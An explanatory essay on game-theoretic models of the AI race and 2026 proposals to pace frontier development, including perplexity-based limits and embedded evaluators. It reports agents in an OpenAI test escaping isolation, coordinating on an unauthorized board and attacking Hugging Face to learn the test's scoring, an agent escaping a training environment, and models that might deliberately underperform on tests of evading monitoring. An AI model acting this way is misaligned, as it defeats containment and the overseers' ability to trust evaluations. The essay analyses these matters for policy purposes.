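Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that if the danger is large enough, a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has no such risk and can still win, so a "pause" in this model means developing the technology as safely as possible rather than giving it up.

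Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. W measures the winner's advantage, and σ measures uncertainty about how to build the technology. When σ is low, a state with even a small lead in capability usually wins the race.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race. If one pauses, its chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12%, because the other state will probably win. If the other then pauses too, the chance of catastrophe falls to zero. A state therefore needs a much stronger reason to pause alone than to join a rival that is already pausing.

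Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, let s = 0.85 be the chance that a racing winner's system is safe, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state should join a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1,

and pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

In the example, the right-hand sides are about 5.2q − 1 and 19.7q − 1. Together, the two states' conditions produce four situations:

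- *Preemption*: both states race.
- *Trust*: both racing and both pausing are equilibria, so each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- *Subversion*: the leading state pauses and the laggard races.
- *Safe harmony*: both states pause.

The table shows the values of C that lead to each situation.

| Leading state's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
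|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A state with a long lead gives up little by pausing, because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state has more to gain from cutting corners, so only a greater danger will stop it. When the states are equal, both have a lot to gain from cutting corners, so trust matters over a wide range of C.

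A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. With W = 0.7, two equal states can both pause once C reaches 0.8, and must both pause once it reaches 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 also makes pausing easier, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning. It lowers the original limits on C from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states now see losing control as worse than they used to, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it does not show whether any leader thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Some of the evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium and employs two of the paper's seven authors.

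The model ends when one state develops superintelligence, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might still build a dangerous system. One state's pause would then remove less of the danger, which would bring their result closer to Tan's.

### Older models of safety and speed

Roussel and colleagues built on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if it wins without one, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, where e measures the *enmity* between teams.

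Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses safety s = μ/(en), or full safety if this is above 1.

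Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in most cases. The table applies the report's formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

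When everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team needs only enough speed to beat the runner-up. If the two are close in capability, the strongest team gives up most of its safety to stay ahead.

A larger shared loss has the same effect as a lower enmity parameter, e. With e = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. If the value of a disaster fell from 0 to −1, losing to a safe rival would be only half as far below winning as a disaster is. This is the same as cutting e to 0.5, which lowers the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. The shared loss does not cancel out in this model, because a team that takes more care makes a disaster less likely if it wins.

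Later work changed the result about information. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the article *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out that in the older model even the smallest lead guarantees a win. When luck also affects who wins, knowing rivals' capabilities is often safer than knowing only one's own, because teams that do not know their position in the race keep taking risks.

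Emery and colleagues also consider races in which the losers, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The danger rises as the losers' safety matters more, because losers tend to be weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

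Dziuda explained this to UChicago News much as Tan would. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether it raced or not, so it may as well try to win. Suppose ten firms each have a 10% chance of winning a prize of 100, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe costing every firm 40, whether nine or ten of them race. A firm that races expects to lose 2, but one that drops out expects to lose 12. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way, so it doesn't affect whether a firm takes part, but it does affect how much the firm spends on safety, because that spending reduces the danger.

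Cutting the industry's resources may therefore not make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on AGI's danger changes direction at the critical market size. According to UChicago News, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can then spend more on safety as well as on speed.

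### What a limited disaster changes

Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow the race much by itself, though many people expect it to. Tan's examples include a financial crash set off by trading software and a program that cuts off power to hospitals. Such an event might convince players that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but they would all share that loss, so it cancels out. If each player also thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the savior premium makes them hurry. The exception is a disaster severe enough to bring in new rules that change what players gain or lose.

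But a limited disaster is probably better evidence about how likely a catastrophe is than about how bad it would be. Suppose the disaster lowers the players' estimate of π from 80% to 50%. When the loss cancels completely, the prize they require rises only from 12.5 to 20. If D is 100 and each sees a 50% chance that the other would hold back, the required prize rises from 25 to 70. The disaster is therefore a much more effective warning among players who think they can influence one another.

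A public disaster may also strengthen that belief, since each player knows that the others have seen it too. In Roussel and colleagues' example with equal states, a warning that raised C from 1 to 2 would turn preemption into trust. Both states could then pause, but only if each believed that the other would.

How much a warning should change beliefs depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose developers see a 10% chance that their next systems could escape control, and a 60% chance that such systems would cause a limited incident first. If controllable systems cause similar incidents 10% of the time, an incident raises the estimated danger to 40%, and a quiet period lowers it to 5%. If dangerous systems cause an incident only 15% of the time, an incident raises the estimate to just 14%. Developers who expect a clear warning may therefore be wrongly reassured by a quiet period.

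### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

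The break-in showed that OpenAI's isolation measures had failed and that large numbers of agents could work together without permission, but it showed much less about how bad a catastrophe would be. By the reasoning above, the break-in should have lowered estimates of π. It could also have convinced OpenAI's rivals that their own precautions were better, giving them a reason to hurry.

Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026) calls the hack a "stark warning" for Washington and Beijing, because winning will matter little if the race creates hazards that no country can contain. Tan's model gives a reason to doubt this argument, because a danger that nobody can escape cancels out in it.

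Support for slowing down became more public in the following months. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development, and the heads of several other AI companies soon backed the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. On September 29, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed.

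It is hard to tell how much of this the break-in caused. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said in January that they would favor a pause or a slowdown if their competitors joined in. Amodei doubted then whether anyone could enforce such an agreement. These leaders did not need a disaster to persuade them of the danger, and the accord did not solve the enforcement problem.

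Gan's calculations suggest that safety rules would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less without a limit on speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on capability research would lower it to 4%.

### How liability would change each firm's choice

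If a firm has to pay for a disaster that it causes, the payment reduces the leader's payoff but not the follower's, so it does not cancel. With S = 0 and a liability of F, Tan's rivals deploy when the prize reaches

V = (I + (1 − π)F)/π.

In the example where D is 100, a liability of 50 raises the required prize from 12.5 to 25, and a liability of 200 raises it to 62.5, the same as the planner's. Tan calls this the *double liability rule* because F has to be twice the loss to each player to match the planner's required prize.

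Making a firm pay for the harm it does to others is normally enough, because the firm already has reason to avoid its own loss. In Tan's model, the firm ignores its own loss too, because it expects to suffer that loss whether or not it deploys. If the rival would deploy only with probability ρ, the right liability is (1 + ρ)D, which falls to D when waiting is sure to prevent the disaster. These amounts count only harm to the two players, so the full liability would be larger.

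No firm could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to collect. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Under Tan's formula, a firm pays only if there is a disaster, so a penalty it is certain to pay could be much smaller. In the example, losing a deposit of 40 would deter an uncertified deployment as much as a 20% chance of having to pay 200.

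Ordinary liability also depends on someone tracing the harm to its source. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a firm has a 50% chance of paying 100 in ten years and discounts the future at 5% a year, the expected liability is equivalent to paying only about 31 today.

Lawsuits over smaller incidents avoid some of these problems. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state called the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". Tan argues that the same failures cause both survivable and existential disasters, so a penalty that reduces one should reduce the other. This is plausible for failures of isolation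 if firms expect penalties large enough to change how they run their next test.

Gan's main scenario gives a rough idea of how much liability could reduce the risk. If each lab counted the full hazard from its own research, it would cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to about 3%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. If arriving first brought no advantage but the labs still ignored part of the hazard, the chance would be 12%. A common rule would reduce it to 6%. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they took society's losses into account.

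Liability leaves the prize for winning in place, so Tan suggests combining it with a *windfall clause*, an agreement to share the profits from AGI. In the example, giving the follower 40% of the prize would delay deployment as much as a liability of 200. An equal split would remove the incentive to be first.

Strong liability could also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, but can also lead them to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments. A heavy penalty for the first firm to fail would give firms more reason to wait, and if the technology turns out to be safe, waiting delays its benefits.

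Courts can hold companies liable, but Tan's players are sovereign states, and no court could make the United States or China pay for a catastrophe. A deposit or a shared prize between states would therefore require a treaty.

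## Limits on AI capability that rivals could measure and check

Most of the race models assume that rivals can see each other's level. A treaty or private agreement to slow down would need a measure of capability, a limit on that measure, and a way to check that everyone keeps to it. AI developers have not agreed on any of the three, and the main proposals of 2026 tried to supply them.

An agreed limit would give developers a known line in place of an unknown threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, a known threshold gave players an incentive that worked, because contributing one chip too few brought on the whole loss. An agreed limit would not create that incentive by itself, because a developer who goes slightly past it adds only a little danger. The other developers would have to notice the breach and respond.

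### From conditional offers to a proposed limit

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei offered to slow down, but their offers depended on what their competitors did, so neither offer required anyone to act.

In June, Anthropic wanted the top AI companies to work out a coordinated way to pause development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, 2026). Within days, OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

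The "Pacing the Frontier" statement came out on July 28. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SmarterX). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not ask for a stop or a pause.

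*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a count from that first evening, when about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, including its DeepMind unit. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. These shares understate support among the people who make decisions, because many of the best-known researchers signed. But signing required little of them and left their employers free to continue at full speed.

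In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further and made a commitment on Anthropic's behalf. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming it. It does not mean halting training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. With current models, he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on the same assumption, that safety work goes fastest when researchers can study the dangerous system itself.

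Amodei proposes three steps:

- Every leading developer gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

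On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's scores for how well its models predict text and suggested that developers use such scores to set shared standards. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

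This is close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the frontier advances only as fast as the safety line. Both firms can see the line in the model, but under OpenAI's proposal someone would have to judge whether it had moved.

### How perplexity works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its *loss* on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the next three tokens of a text. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. *Perplexity* is e to the power of the average loss, here 2.15. The model was slightly more uncertain than if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 would have an average loss of 0.61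 and a perplexity of 1.83.

OpenAI published its models' average loss, or log-perplexity, on the company's own code after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

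The decline in pretraining loss has sped up sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text was short.

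Perplexity has advantages as a basis for limits, starting with the fact that it is a single number developers already track. Pachocki argues that most other training methods only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers limits on perplexity to limits on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

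Perplexity does not show where the threshold lies. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, since part of any text is unpredictable. A model that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 has covered half of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.6, but only an eighth if the floor is 0.3. The same small drop in loss could therefore mean very different gains in ability.

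### Why a loss limit could miss the threshold

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan shares Anthropic's loss curve and welcomes work on common measures, but names three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

First, pretraining loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards. The table's figures come from Kaplan's post, as reported in an AI-written Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

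| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the most capable of the four. In the Chinese press, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) notes the same reversal. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's level would therefore have let through most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

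The second drawback is that developers could easily manipulate the score. 凤凰网 explains Kaplan's concern that a change in training can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would do badly on ordinary text wherever a Z came up. If one token in 200 contained a Z and the model gave each one a probability of one in a billion, its average loss would rise by about 0.10, which would hide eight months of progress at the 2026 rate.

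Even honest developers can report different losses for models that predict text equally well, because the models may divide it into different numbers of tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 20 on a passage, but one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Developers could avoid this by reporting the loss per character on a shared text, which they would have to keep out of everyone's training data. At present, each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how the companies' losses change over time, but not the losses themselves.

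The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce a model that pursues unintended goals. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

A limit on pretraining loss can fail to keep developers from crossing the threshold if they switch to reinforcement learning. Suppose total capability has safely reached 60 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from there to 100. Another 10 units from pretraining would carry a 25% risk. If the limit rules this out and developers gain 8 units from reinforcement learning instead, the risk is still 20%, although the measured loss has not changed. If each of those units were one and a half times as dangerous as a unit from pretraining, the risk would be 30%, higher than without the limit.

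In a discussion of Kaplan's post, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also use the waiting time to find better pretraining methods. They might then take a much longer step when the limit loosened. In the plain threshold model, one long step is no riskier than several short ones, but it gives developers less chance to notice a warning sign along the way.

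The two companies disagree less than these objections suggest. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki had already conceded that labs are hard to compare, that the floor is unknown and that gains also come from outside pretraining, and had proposed basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements". They think even a simple ban on reaching lower perplexity for a few months would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing AI development. Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

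Kaplan's measures are more directly related to the danger but harder to use as a limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to automated research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model that could evade monitoring might also do badly on purpose in a test of that ability. Pretraining loss is probably harder for a model to fake, though its developer can fake it easily.

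### Models that outsiders cannot see

A limit on released models would not cover the most capable ones. OpenAI's graph includes an unreleased model, and Mowshowitz describes a further gap between it and GPT-6.2, the newest public version. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The evaluation by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, so it cannot measure the gap.

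Even if the gap in loss were known exactly, the time needed to close it would depend on how fast loss was falling. A gap of 0.04 amounts to about three months at the 2026 rate but almost two years at the earlier rate. An outsider who assumed the earlier rate would greatly overestimate how long public models would take to catch up.

Internal models matter for safety as well as for trust. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a closed training environment. A useful limit would therefore have to apply during training, before anyone decides whether to release the model. Limits on release would become even less relevant if companies responded to the danger by keeping their best models for internal use.

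### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

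OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay would give rivals less reason to trust a promise to stop.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a developer with redaction rights can withhold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers advance. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information.

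Rivals therefore have to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of the evidence behind it. This is a serious weakness when the evidence is ambiguous, as METR says much of it was. It would matter less for a simple numerical limit, because an evaluator could confirm that no model had a loss below 0.70 without revealing how the company trained its models. Perplexity is a poor measure of danger because it is so crude, but this also makes it easier to check. The evaluator would still need enough access to know that the company had disclosed every model and had not manipulated the score.

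Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and a rival that discovers it is close behind may speed up. A company could avoid this by giving its scores only to evaluators, who would tell its rivals whether it had kept to the limit.

### Who would enforce a limit, and who would gain

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that passed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies later supply these details, but until then each can decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which suggests that a company will sometimes stop on its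 own. But it paused only after an accident, and a temporary halt is a much smaller sacrifice than staying behind a limit while a rival passes it.

The companies may not be free to make a binding agreement among themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside the labs that working together would get them into trouble under competition law. Amodei also expects some useful forms of coordination to need government support. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, since an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly resembles a cartel. As in *Racing to Ruin*, the limit that is best for the firms may not be best for everyone else.

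A slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for restraint, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. How much a leader gains depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader at 60 units of capability and a follower at 50 each advance by 10 a year. If both must stop at 60, the follower catches up within a year, but if both must slow to 5 a year, the leader stays 10 units ahead and its lead in time doubles from one year to two.

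Leaders should therefore prefer speed limits, and followers a fixed ceiling. Amodei's outline for a law includes speed limits, and his September essay presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. His concern about safety may still be sincere, and a speed limit may still reduce the danger. Anthropic's support for a ceiling that let its rivals catch up would be better evidence of its motives, because the company would lose its lead.

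States that stay outside an agreement pose a different problem. Amodei supports cooperation with China on AI safety but also wants to keep restricting exports to it. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline does not show how far either country has advanced or commit either to a limit.

If only frontier systems are dangerous, an outsider adds no danger until it reaches the members' limit. If it is nine months behind when the members stop and keeps advancing at its usual speed, it reaches the limit nine months later. The members then have to let it pass or give up the limit themselves. Export controls could lengthen this period by slowing the outsider, though they may also make it less willing to join. With a nine-month lead, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require slowing China down or bringing it into the agreement.
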